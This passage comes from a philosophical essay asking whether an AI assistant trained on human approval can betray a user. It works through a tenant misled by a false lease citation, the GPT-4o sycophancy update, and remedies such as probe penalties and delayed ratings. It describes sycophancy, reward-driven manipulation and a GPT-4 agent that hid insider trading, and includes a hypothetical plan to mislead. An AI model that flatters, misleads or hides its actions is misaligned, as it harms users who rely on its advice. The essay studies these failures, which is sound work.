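Ryan repeats an example from Potter that closely fits this case. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know that, they can rely on him and he can disappoint them, but he cannot betray them, because they never trusted him. The developer knew that the model answered as it did because training had rewarded such answers. Relying on that training is more like relying on the employer's fear than on a colleague's good will.

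A salesman who inflates his figures to get a bonus lets his employer down, perhaps badly, but one who passes the customer list to a competitor is disloyal. If we treat the model as a kind of employee, its rising scores resemble the inflated figures, because they made its work look better than it was and no competitor gained from them. The people whose approval raised the scores were working for the developer.

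### The tenant

The tenant is a stronger candidate for betrayal. A landlord and tenant have opposed interests under a lease, so the assistant could take a side. If the developer had advertised it as being on the tenant's side, that would be a promise of loyalty to the tenant over the landlord. Such a promise would go further than the passer-by's promise to the gang, because he offered only to keep quiet and never claimed to be one of them.

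A notice that the assistant can make mistakes would not cancel the promise, because it concerns the assistant's competence and not its loyalty. Stout allows that a citizen who successfully disavowed any commitment to a country's interests would not really betray anyone by working against it, but a warning about mistakes is not a disavowal of that kind. Clients know that a solicitor may be wrong about the law, and they still expect her not to act secretly for the other side.

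But Stout requires the betrayer to have made the commitment, and the developer made this promise, not the model. A gang member can't make a passer-by an accomplice by telling the others that the passer-by has joined. The model might itself produce the words "I'm on your side". The developer could certainly commit itself that way, but whether a model can is as uncertain as whether it can have good will.

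The tenant has a slightly stronger case under Cogley's account. He says a person can trust someone merely by believing that they have the right kind of relationship and that the other will come through, but the trust is reasonable only if the relationship is what the person believes it is. Madoff's clients trusted him and believed he was their friend as well as their adviser, but he wasn't their friend. The tenant could make the same mistake about an assistant, though nobody has shown that an assistant could be her friend, whereas Madoff could have been a friend to his clients.

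If the tenant had talked to the assistant every day for two years, and it had kept notes on what she told it, she would have something like the shared history that Margalit looks for in thick relations, and like the familiarity that made the dry cleaner's customer feel betrayed. But that customer's relationship also included concern on both sides. The New York Review of Books describes the shock of betrayal in love or friendship as the discovery that one is not special to the other person after all. If Ryan is right that nothing matters to an AI, the tenant would never have been special to the assistant, even after two years.

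### Whether approval can be a rival

Even if the assistant owed the tenant loyalty, Fletcher's condition would still require a rival for that loyalty. The landlord gained from the wrong answer, but nothing in the training favoured landlords. The raters' approval is the more plausible rival.

A rival in Fletcher's sense need not be an enemy. A new lover may wish the old partner no harm and want only what the old partner had a claim to. The tenant had been led to expect answers that served her interests, but the one she got was shaped by what had pleased other people, who lost nothing by approving it. She was left owing the rent. A financial adviser who recommends whatever pays him the highest commission treats his clients in a similar way, and we would naturally call him disloyal.

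But his commission comes from a firm that wants the client's money, whereas the raters were standing in for users. Their approval was supposed to track what was good for people like the tenant, and it failed to. A trainee solicitor who writes advice to impress her supervisor, neglecting the client's problem, serves the client badly, but she has not changed sides, because the supervisor acts for the same client. Her self-interest does not make it a betrayal either. On Stout's account, a getaway driver who fails to bring the car because she preferred to stay in bed has only let the gang down.

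Timing is also a problem, because the raters had finished their work before the tenant asked anything. The assistant had nobody left to please at her expense. Similarly, a man isn't being unfaithful if he answers his wife in ways that used to please an earlier partner, though it may be irritating.

The result changes if the ratings come from people with their own interests. Suppose the developer had bought its ratings from landlords, who marked down any answer that told tenants about their rights, and had then sold the assistant as being on the tenant's side. Training would have disposed the assistant to favour landlords while appearing to serve tenants. A tenant's complaint would be much closer to the gang's complaint against the informer, although she might still have to direct it at the developer.

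If the assistant learned from users' own thumbs-up clicks, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, the tenant would be rating it herself, with no separate group of raters involved. She would be pleased to hear that she could leave early, even though it would be in her interest to know that she couldn't. An assistant trained to please her would be like a flatterer, who gives bad advice but hasn't sided with anyone else against her. There would be a third party only if someone else profited from keeping her pleased, as a company that depends on her subscription does.

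## Can something nobody chose be a betrayal?

Even if the assistant owed the tenant loyalty and the raters' approval could count as a rival for that loyalty, nobody decided to put the raters first. If the assistant's habit of winning approval was disloyal, it is hard to say when the disloyalty happened.

### Why betrayal seems to need a choice

A getaway driver who tells the police about a robbery betrays her gang. Suppose instead that she talks in her sleep on a night train, and a detective in the next berth hears the whole plan. The gang goes to prison either way. They could be angry with her for taking the train if she knew she talked in her sleep, but she didn't betray them. Betraying them would have meant taking someone else's side, which nobody can do while asleep.

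People say that a blush betrays embarrassment or a slip of the tongue betrays a secret. In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Stout treats this as a looser use of the word. Someone who gives away a fact about himself through an unconscious gesture has not really betrayed anything. For example, a poker player whose hands shake when he holds a good card has not wronged the friend who lent him his stake.

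The sleeping driver also didn't know what she was doing. Neil Levy argues in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* (2005) that people do not control what they do not know about. Someone who walks across a lawn crushes grass and moves the air, but does not control these effects. Levy is a volitionist, which means he thinks responsibility depends on control, so he concludes that responsibility requires knowledge too. An assistant that couldn't tell what clause 14 was about would not meet that requirement.

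The source of the disposition also matters. If a hypnotist made the driver recite the plan whenever she saw a uniform, the gang's complaint would be against the hypnotist. Shkolnikov similarly compares a language model to a person given a misleading script and told to read it out in a certain situation. The listener is deceived, but the strategy came from the script. The comparison excuses the person a little too easily, because someone who understood the script could refuse to read it, whereas the assistant had no chance to refuse its training.

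### Three people who never set out to betray anyone

At a dinner you can't attend, a colleague tells the other guests that you stole your best idea. Your oldest friend knows this is false but keeps quiet because he is afraid of the colleague. Stout counts this sort of silence as a betrayal.

The silent friend had no plan and no malice toward you, but he did have a choice. In *Involuntary Sins*, the philosopher Robert Adams (1985) argues that people are to blame for many things they never chose, yet even he would count this silence as voluntary. He defines something as in my voluntary control if I would do it right away when I fully tried, chose or meant to, and not otherwise. Cowardice explains why the friend didn't fully try to speak, but it doesn't show that he was unable to.

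Carelessness is a better example. You tell a friend in confidence that you are leaving your husband, and three days later she mentions it while telling someone about her weekend. She had forgotten it was a secret, so she did not decide to reveal it. You might well feel betrayed. *Betrayal and Friendship* traces the word "betrayal" to the Latin for "to hand over" and allows that a betrayal may be unintended.

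Her slip was no more deliberate than the driver's sleep-talking, so if it was worse, the reason must be her attitude to you. If she guards her own secrets so well that nobody at work knows her age, the slip suggests that she cared less about your secret than about her own. If she lets her own secrets out as freely as yours, she simply has a poor memory for what is private. You would be wise to stop confiding in her, but she seems to have let you down rather than betrayed you.

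Imagine a woman whose parents rewarded her from the age of four for repeating to them what the neighbours said about the government. At twenty she informs on a friend who had confided in her, because it seems the obvious thing to do. The friend goes to prison, and most people would say that the woman betrayed the friend. She chose to inform but did not choose the values that made informing seem right, so the example counts against the idea that betrayers must have chosen the values behind their acts.

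Only the careless friend made no choice at the time. A volitionist could still point to the friend's earlier choices, such as never trying to become more careful. The assistant made no such earlier choices, because it had no opportunity to improve itself before training.

### Blame without choice

Adams starts with anger. People can't decide to be calm the way they can decide to sit down, but he thinks unjust anger is a moral fault even in someone who doesn't express it. A volitionist might answer that the angry person is to blame for the earlier choices that let their temper grow.

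Adams tests that answer with a case of ingratitude, in which you realise that you resent a woman who has made great sacrifices for you, because you hate being in anyone's debt. You may have made things worse by treating her coldly, but you did that because you were already ungrateful. Perhaps you should have fought the feeling, but you hadn't noticed it, because you cared more about thinking well of yourself than about knowing the truth, which is another fault you didn't choose. Each time you look for a choice to blame, you find an earlier involuntary fault.

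But he doesn't blame people for everything about themselves. Nobody is at fault for lacking musical talent. He tentatively suggests that people are directly responsible for a state of mind if it is directed at something, as resentment is directed at a person, and if it responds to information rich enough for a fairly adequate moral understanding of that thing. Young children often lack the experience needed for such an understanding.

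Adams applies the test to an officer brought up in the Hitler Youth who does not understand his duty to civilians. The philosopher Alan Donagan had written that such a man might not be culpable. Adams disagrees, because the officer knew that the civilians were human beings, and that was enough information. The officer's upbringing gives him a claim to mercy, but he is still "a fitting object of reproach". Adams would presumably judge the informer the same way. Adams does not think the state should punish anyone for an attitude alone, but reproach requires no official authority, and accusing a friend of betrayal is a reproach.

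Angela Smith reached a similar position in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005). On her "rational relations view", people are responsible for an attitude if it reflects their evaluative judgements, or views about what matters and how much. In her thesis, *Attitudes, Agency, and Responsibility*, she argued that a mental state is ours because of its connection to such judgements, whether or not we chose it. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012), she defended a unified account of responsibility against David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three kinds. She holds that being responsible for something means being answerable for it, so others can reasonably ask for one's reasons.

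In Smith's best-known example, from her own life, she forgot a close friend's birthday, and both of them felt she owed an apology. She had not chosen to forget, but forgetting can show how much a person cares.

### Bad without being to blame

Levy agrees that attitudes can be bad and that we can think less of people for having them, but he denies that this always amounts to blame. He thinks attributionists have to show that a bad attitude is also blameworthy, and that their arguments fail to show this.

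He objects, for example, to the idea that people are responsible for their attitudes because reason can in principle change them. The fact that cars in general can be steered doesn't help a driver whose steering wheel has fallen off. If actual control matters, then lacking it is an excuse, and if control doesn't matter, attributionists shouldn't appeal to it.

Levy also thinks the birthday apology proves little. Someone who steps on another passenger's foot in a crowded subway says sorry to make clear that she did not mean to. She is denying responsibility. Unless Smith could reasonably have done something to make herself more likely to remember, Levy thinks her apology was of this kind and reassured her friend that she still cared.

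This works better for the birthday than for the careless friend. "I didn't mean to" would be little comfort if you knew that the friend never let her own secrets slip. Levy could reply that if she could keep her own secrets, she could have kept yours, so she had the control he requires. That would explain why she is more to blame than someone who forgets everything, but not why her lapse looks like disloyalty and theirs doesn't.

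Someone can commit a betrayal without deserving much blame for it. A prisoner who gives up his comrades' names under torture has betrayed them, though few people would condemn him. The informer's friend might come to pity the informer and still be right to say that the informer betrayed her. So a volitionist about blame could accept that an unchosen upbringing leads to real betrayals. But the prisoner and the informer both knew what they were telling and to whom, and no one has shown that the tenant's assistant did.

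### When someone else supplies the values

If people can be to blame for values they never chose, it seems a mad scientist could make anyone blameworthy overnight by implanting bad values. Smith answered that an implanted attitude would not really belong to the person. Someone who woke up hating her sister, with no beliefs or values to support the hatred, could not sensibly be asked to defend it.

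Daniel Miller argues in *Answerability, Blameworthiness, and History* that this answer fails if the scientist is thorough enough. He adapts an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Jason has devoted his life to charity. One night, neuroscientists implant a new set of values in him and remove any old ones that conflict with them. He wakes up believing the world would be better without the "weaklings" he used to help. He remembers his earlier life and supposes he has come to his senses.

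The new values are also what Mele calls "unsheddable" for a year, which means nothing Jason could think or experience in that time would lead him to give them up. His hostility to people in need now fits his other attitudes and reflects his own judgements, so Smith's theory seems to make him blameworthy. Miller thinks he obviously isn't, and that although Jason has become a bad person, it would be wrong to resent him for it.

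Miller proposes that people are not to blame for a value if they acquired it in a way that completely bypassed their reason and have been unable to shed it ever since. His view does not require anyone to have chosen their values, so it is not volitionism. Mele also holds that people may not be responsible if they acquired their values in the wrong way.

Harry Frankfurt took the opposite view. He thought that a manipulator could give someone a new character, and that the person would then be responsible for the choices it led him to make. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt saw no reason why it should matter whether a person or nature caused them. Michael McKenna, who is undecided, points out that this view is less harsh than it sounds. We can hold Jason responsible for having his values but not for acquiring them, and still say that the neuroscientists seriously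 wronged him.

Derk Pereboom reaches a much broader conclusion, that nobody deserves blame for their actions if factors beyond our control determine them. He argues from four cases in which a man reasons selfishly and commits a murder. In the first two, neuroscientists created the man and caused him to reason that way. In the third, strict training at home and in his community caused it. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that could make the man responsible in one but not the other.

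Training a model resembles the operation on Jason in some ways. The algorithm changed the assistant's parameters without giving it reasons, and the assistant could not have argued with the change. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model. A user might talk the assistant out of citing irrelevant clauses in one conversation, but it would still tend to cite them for the next user. So if the assistant had values, Miller's condition might well excuse it.

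But Jason had values of his own before the operation, and the neuroscientists overrode them. A language model starts as random numbers, with no values for training to override, so training did not wrong the assistant in the way the neuroscientists wronged Jason. It is also unclear whether training can bypass a capacity for reasoning that doesn't exist yet. Children also acquire many dispositions before they can reason about them, and we still hold adults responsible for some of what those dispositions lead them to do.

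The assistant is closer to the man Pereboom's neuroscientists created. Frankfurt would not count starting out with values that somebody else designed as an excuse. Pereboom would, but if determinism is true, his argument would also excuse the informer and the rest of us, so it gives the assistant no special excuse.

By contrast, the model that learned to manipulate Williams and colleagues' simulated users had already had some training and had behaved well beforehand. If it had any values then, it was much more like Jason. The method was still gentler than surgery in one respect, because this kind of training reinforces answers that the model itself has produced, whereas the neuroscientists wrote Jason's new values for him. It is a little like parents laughing whenever their child fibs, except that the child can eventually ask himself why he does it.

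Levy raises a further problem for attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon, who think that a permanent change of character can be attributed to a person but a temporary one due to illness or injury can't. If a neuroscientist altered a man's character and stored the brain tissue she removed, then on their view whether he is to blame today would depend on whether she puts it back tomorrow. The same problem could arise for the tenant's assistant, because developers can keep earlier versions of their models and restore them. It would be strange if the tenant's complaint about the assistant's answer on Tuesday depended on whether the company brought back last month's version on Friday. If the assistant can be disloyal at all, whether it was disloyal depends on what its disposition expressed when it answered her.

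### What the habit would have to express

Attributionism doesn't require that a failing be chosen, but it does require that the failing express something. Adams says that we can blame people for involuntary facial expressions, such as a supercilious look, because of the states of mind they express. If a damaged nerve caused the same look, it would express nothing, so we couldn't blame the person for it. To have an attributionist complaint against the assistant, the tenant would have to show that its citation was more like the look that expresses a state of mind than the one caused by nerve damage.

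Smith holds that the failing must reflect an evaluative judgement, but this need not be a conscious belief. Miller quotes her description of such judgements as "tendencies to regard things as having evaluative significance". On her account, a cruel person doesn't treat hurting others as a reason to avoid doing something. The assistant's equivalent would be a tendency to treat the tenant's need for the truth as less important than giving an answer people would like.

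A developer could test for such a tendency by giving the assistant the same lease and changing what depends on the answer. In one conversation the user is about to give notice on her home, and in another she is inventing a tenant for a short story. If the assistant cites irrelevant clauses equally often in both, the habit probably doesn't reflect how much the user's interests count. If it is more careful when someone could lose money, those interests seem to carry some weight. The tenant would have the strongest complaint if the assistant was generally careful but became careless with the truth whenever a user clearly hoped for a particular answer.

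People's values also affect more than one habit. The careless friend's attitude to you would affect what she remembered about you and whether she asked how you were. If the assistant cited clauses for effect and also left out penalties, played down deadlines and discouraged users from checking the lease, a general tendency to put approval first would explain this better than four unrelated habits.

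Smith also thinks that an evaluative judgement must be open in principle to reasons. Suppose a user explains that a false citation could cost her a month's rent. If the assistant then took more care with citations and also began to mention penalties, her explanation would have changed more than a single habit. If it apologised and cited another irrelevant clause two sentences later, the habit would seem more like an accent, which doesn't change in response to reasons. Even good results on all of these tests would show only that something in the assistant plays the role that values play in people, which would not satisfy someone who thinks that valuing requires feelings.

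Adams counts a lack of concern for other people as a fault, but it is a fault only in something capable of concern. A letting agent who doesn't care whether his answers are true shows disregard for his clients because he is capable of caring. The assistant may not be, in which case its indifference to the tenant is no more a fault than the lease's.

It also isn't enough that the assistant's training text contained plenty of information about debt and eviction. Adams requires the state of mind to be a response to rich information, and a law library contains such information without responding to it. The tenant's message that she planned to move out would matter more if it changed how carefully the assistant answered.

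If the habit expresses no evaluative stance, attributionism agrees with volitionism that the assistant has a defect, perhaps a dangerous one, but has not been disloyal. Levy remarks that psychopaths who can't grasp a moral demand challenge other people's moral standing only in the sense that a tsunami does. The comparison would fit an assistant without values, whether or not it fits psychopaths.

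Smith objects to calling people bad while denying that they are to blame, because she thinks this denies that they are moral agents. But the assistant may not be a moral agent, in which case her objection would not apply to it.

If the habit does express a stance, the views differ on whether to hold that stance against the assistant. Frankfurt presumably would, and Adams probably would too if the assistant was responding to rich enough information. Miller's condition might excuse the assistant, and Levy would excuse it unless it had some control over what it did. On Frankfurt's and Adams's views, an assistant that had also committed itself to the tenant's side could have betrayed her without choosing to.

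### A reflex and a plan

Some model behavior looks much more deliberate than a habit of citing clauses. Shkolnikov discusses an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4 played an investment manager in a simulated company. It received an inside tip, traded on it and hid this from its manager, although the prompt had not told it to lie.

Suppose the tenant's assistant had written before answering that nothing in the lease allowed her to leave early, that she would probably accept any answer with a clause number in it, and that clause 14 would do. Its answer could still have been word for word the one she got. But if she had mentioned that she had clause 14 open in front of her, an assistant following this plan would have had a reason to change its answer, while one with only the habit would probably have cited clause 14 anyway.

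A plan comes much closer to meeting Levy's conditions, because the assistant has stated that the clause does not support the answer and could still give a different one. Training gave it the capacity to plan, but that would not automatically excuse it. Levy says that people don't choose to have the capacity for choice but can still be responsible for what they do with it. To be responsible, though, they must be able to grasp moral reasons, and a plan to mislead someone does not show that the planner can.

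The written reasoning also doesn't prove that the plan produced the answer. It is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses it as input when writing the answer. Researchers could test the connection by editing the plan and seeing whether the answer changes.

Even a real plan may be part of a role. Shkolnikov points out that Scheurer and colleagues supplied the investment manager's role and objective, and that changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model traded on the tip. An actor who plays Iago betrays nobody, but the tenant wasn't watching a play. An actor who gave her false legal advice in character would owe her an explanation.

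Volitionists will think a plan to mislead is worse than a habit of misleading, but attributionists needn't agree. A man who tells one lie under great pressure may be more honest than a man who slightly distorts the truth in every conversation without noticing. If the assistant had values, its everyday answers would probably be better evidence of them than a plan it made in response to an unusual prompt.

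### A habit the model can report

Suppose someone asks the assistant whether it tends to cite clauses that don't support its answers, and it says yes. It might only be repeating what people have written about language models. A developer could check by training two copies of the assistant, one with the habit and one without, and asking both the same question. If only the copy with the habit said yes, its answer would have some connection to the habit itself.

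An accurate report of the habit would still not make it voluntary. A man with a facial tic can describe it accurately and predict when it will happen, but it still happens to him. By contrast, someone who keeps interrupting people can catch himself and wait once a friend has pointed it out.

Levy says that telling someone about a flaw is a step towards bringing it under their control. They may be responsible for it from then on, even if they weren't before. He adds that naming the flaw may not be enough. Someone with a racist upbringing, for example, also needs to hear why racism is wrong.

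Levy argues that a person is guilty of cruelty only if they know what cruelty is and know that the particular act is cruel, unless their ignorance is their own fault. An assistant that could say it sometimes cites the wrong clause might still not recognise that it was doing so with clause 14. A report it made to another user yesterday would not help the tenant unless that knowledge was available in her conversation.

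According to Adams, we tend to blame people more for a bad attitude if they know about it and do nothing, and less if they are struggling to change. He doesn't think the knowledge in itself makes the attitude worse. The struggle has to come from a decent motive, since Adams would give no credit to someone who tried to improve his character only to see whether he could. So an assistant that checked its citations because a user told it to would show that it could check them, but not that it cared about getting them right.

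By Adams's definition, the assistant has voluntary control over the habit, as with the interruption but not the tic, only if it could leave the citation out right away if it tried. A developer could test this by having it check each clause before answering and say whether the clause supports the answer. If it correctly identified the false citations but kept them in despite clear instructions to remove them, the habit would be more like a tic. If it removed them when told to, it would have the ability, although the user would have supplied the effort. The clearest sign of control would be noticing and correcting the problem without a reminder.

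An assistant that couldn't stop giving false citations might still be able to warn people about them. A driver who has seizures doesn't choose to have them, but he can choose whether to drive. Similarly, an assistant that knew it often cited the wrong clause could tell the tenant to read clause 14 before giving notice. If it could have warned her and didn't, its silence would be its own act, even if the false citation might just have happened to it. And if it recognised that clause 14 was about subletting and could have left it out, but cited it anyway because she would like the answer, it would be misleading to say that nobody chose the false citation.

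## Have the people who trained and released the model betrayed those it misled?

If anyone betrayed the tenant, it was more likely the company that made the assistant than the assistant itself, which had no say in its own training. The company chose to give raters only three minutes to judge an answer about a lease, and it trained the assistant on their approval. It then invited people with real leases to rely on the assistant and charged them to use it.

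Ryan objects that calling AI trustworthy "diverts responsibility" from the people who develop and use it, which is a reason to consider those people first. He was responding to a 2019 proposal by an expert group advising the European Commission that people should be able to trust AI technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it and the wider systems it belongs to. A tenant who blames the chatbot for treachery may never ask who decided on three minutes. If a letting agency had put the assistant on its website, the agency would also owe the tenant an explanation.

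The company designed the scores, though it can reply that they misled it and that it never wanted false citations. It is in the position of a restaurant owner who decided to pay her chef a bonus for every clean plate and was misled by the clean plates until she found that he had been halving the portions.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for some harms done by learning machines. Like Levy, he ties responsibility to control and knowledge. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. For a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual. A man who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

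Matthias then imagines an office lift that learns from the traffic in its building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and Matthias regards them as part of the method, not a flaw in the product. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his conclusion as a dilemma. People can accept machines that do things for which no one is responsible, or they can give up the machines and their benefits. Matthias thought giving them up was unrealistic.

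The lift keeps learning while people ride in it, but developers who use RLHF normally stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. So the company could have tested the same model that the tenant would use. It could have asked a housing lawyer to check the model's answers about 200 leases and estimated how often the citations were wrong, even though it could not have predicted what the model would tell her about clause 14.

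In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly mention their dangers, but he separates this from responsibility for the delay itself. Responsibility for the sale matters most in the tenant's case, since she can complain that the company sold advice about leases without finding out how good it was.

Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions several of them, including Tigard, who thinks there is no gap once the concepts are clear. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes demanding answers as one way to find the responsible party. If a friend's carelessness hurts us, we show that we are upset, and the friend may apologise or change their behaviour. Such exchanges help to locate responsibility. The tenant can't get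 a useful apology from the assistant, but she can ask the company why its raters had three minutes, and somebody there can tell her.

This reply shows that the company owes the tenant an explanation, but not yet that it is to blame. A doctor whose patient dies of an unforeseeable reaction owes the family an explanation too, but may have done nothing wrong. Whether the company is to blame depends on what it knew and what it would have known if it had taken more care.

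### Ignorance, negligence and knowing release

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she was driving responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the problem. If she had skipped every check for three years, she would be negligent. If a mechanic had told her that morning that the wheel was loose, and she had offered a friend a ride without mentioning it, she would have knowingly put the friend in danger.

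The company would be like the first driver if its lawyers had tested the assistant on hundreds of leases, found hardly any false citations, and had no reason to expect trouble with a lease like the tenant's. Its ignorance would then be honest, and it would not have betrayed her, just as the stranger who gets the time wrong betrays no one. It might still owe her compensation, as companies sometimes do for faults they could not have found.

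If the company never checked the citations, it was negligent. Negligence usually lets people down without betraying them. On Stout's account, a climber who drops his partner's rope is no traitor, however inattentive he was. The exception is carelessness that follows a pattern. The friend who guarded her own secrets and let yours slip seemed disloyal because she had shown that she could be careful. Suppose the company had paid lawyers to check every kind of answer that might get it sued, but nobody to check the kinds that could only cost users money. It would not have meant to mislead anyone, but its carelessness would show that it put its own interests ahead of its users'.

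The case for betrayal is stronger if the company released the assistant knowing that it misled users. Suppose its managers had read in an internal report that one citation in five did not support the answer, and that users rated those answers highly. They released the assistant unchanged because high ratings sell subscriptions. If they had also advertised it as being on the tenant's side, she would have a strong case for betrayal even on Stout's demanding account, because the company committed itself to her interests and then chose subscription sales when the two conflicted.

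Without the promise of loyalty, knowingly releasing the model would be more like selling a stranger a ladder with a hidden crack. That is a serious wrong, perhaps worse than many betrayals, but it is better described as fraud. If the company had clearly warned the tenant that one citation in five was wrong, it would not have concealed the fault, though she might still have reason to complain about the product.

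Some cases fall between negligence and knowledge. Suppose a manager suspects that the citations are bad and cancels the test to avoid finding out. He can truthfully say that he didn't know, but the tenant would be right to treat him much like someone who knew.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

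OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. It blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also presented as routine OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to behave.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed three days later and was more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main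 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal puts a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of two changes moves the balance 0.6 points towards flattery. Either change alone leaves the candid answer 0.4 points ahead. Together they put the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead, so training now favours it. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights of its training signals, so nobody outside the company can say how close training already was to favouring flattery before the changes.

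The tests before launch mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

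The trial with users could hardly have corrected the training, because both relied largely on whether people liked the model's answers. A wine merchant who sweetens his wine because customers like it sweet won't discover the mistake by asking them whether they like it. Only the expert testers were asking something other than whether people liked the answers.

After the release, OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

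OpenAI can't easily claim it didn't know about the risk. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for its models discouraged it. The year before, Williams and colleagues had shown that training on users' ratings could make a model manipulative, although their users were simulated.

Nothing in either account suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew how the model would behave and released it anyway, and a company that wanted a flattering model would have had little reason to withdraw it after a weekend. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and it had good reason to describe the release as a mistake. But OpenAI also disclosed that it had overruled testers who had doubts, which a company trying only to protect itself could have left out.

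That leaves negligence, which the accounts support fairly well. OpenAI knew of a risk, had no launch test for it and set aside the only warning it received. It is less clear that OpenAI was careless in the selective way that suggests disloyalty. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. So it was less strict about faults that would mainly hurt its own users. But the stricter tests protected the public at least as much as OpenAI, so it is hard to accuse the company of looking after only itself.

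OpenAI had also promised less than the company in the tenant's case did. It said it had designed ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful, which is a much weaker promise than taking the user's side against anyone. On this evidence, OpenAI let its users down, but "betrayed" would be too strong.

The same update would be harder to excuse today, because OpenAI now knows what can go wrong. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems such as deception block a release even when users in a trial liked the model. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it described as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Neither OpenAI nor its main competitors seem to have published how much weight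 they now give these ratings, so outsiders have to take any improvement on trust.

### What a careful developer could have done

A developer is negligent only if it skipped precautions it could reasonably have taken. The company in the tenant's case could easily have given raters half an hour instead of three minutes, or shown them the text of each cited clause next to the answer. Faults that show up only across many conversations are harder to deal with, but researchers had published a test and possible remedies before OpenAI's April update.

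The test comes from a 2023 study of sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used it to evaluate a remedy in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They asked a model to comment on the same poem three times, first with no hint of the user's opinion, then saying that the user really liked the poem, and then that the user really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. Starling-LM, a model trained with reinforcement learning, was more positive than it had been without a hint 70% of the time when the user liked the poem, but only 7% of the time when the user disliked it. The two figures would have been about the same for a model that ignored the user's opinion.

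Papadatos and Freedman then used about 400 labelled examples to train a probe to recognise sycophancy from the reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward, so that flattering answers lost points. They tested this on UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, by generating up to 32 comments on each poem and keeping the one with the highest reward. Selecting by the original reward made the comments more sycophantic, while selecting by the corrected reward made them less sycophantic. A smaller reward model, trained only on artificial preferences, reduced sycophancy even without the correction, and the correction reduced it further.

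Papadatos and Freedman only selected among a model's answers and did not retrain the model, and they warn that probes can be brittle. It would be harsh to call a company negligent for not adopting a method that two researchers had tried on poems four months before the April update. A company's failure to measure the problem is easier to criticise. Papadatos and Freedman spent about $300 on GPT-4 fees for their main experiment, which covered 300 poems. Nobody knows whether the poem test would have detected the problem in the April update, but its cost was no reason to leave it out.

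Shapira and colleagues later worked out how large a penalty of this kind should be. They wanted training to proceed as usual, except that it must not make agreement with false beliefs more common than it was in the base model. They proved that the smallest change that achieves this is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing answer to a given question. The amount is

(1/β) × log(*M*₁ / *M*₀),

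where *M*₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base model's agreeing answers and *M*₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because training is already pushing towards correction.

In the simplest of the earlier examples, where misleading answers had a reward of 1 and candid ones 0, the penalty is exactly 1 point, whatever the value of β. It cancels the raters' preference, so the misleading share stays at 30% instead of climbing to 54% or 90%. The share does not fall either, because Shapira and colleagues designed the penalty to stop training from making a model more misleading, not to fix a model that was already misleading.

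They published the penalty in 2026, too late for OpenAI to have used it in 2025, and they have not tested it in training. The penalty also needs a reliable detector. The developer has to know which users' beliefs are false and which answers agree with them, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. To protect the tenant, the detector would have to identify clause 14 as being about subletting, which the raters had no time to do.

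Another remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that people who rate advice on the spot have to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the guess. Waiting for real results would be slow and could hurt people, so the researchers simulated the results, using the same kind of simulated shop as in *Machine Bullshit*. A language model played the customer, decided whether to buy, found out whether the product had the right feature, and only then rated the assistant, so the assistant could not raise its score by giving the customer false hopes.

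They then ran a study of 200 people to compare an assistant trained on immediate ratings with one trained on ratings given after the simulated result. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about the products before deciding whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return their purchases. The researchers also scored each decision, giving −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the full 1 for the lowest price.

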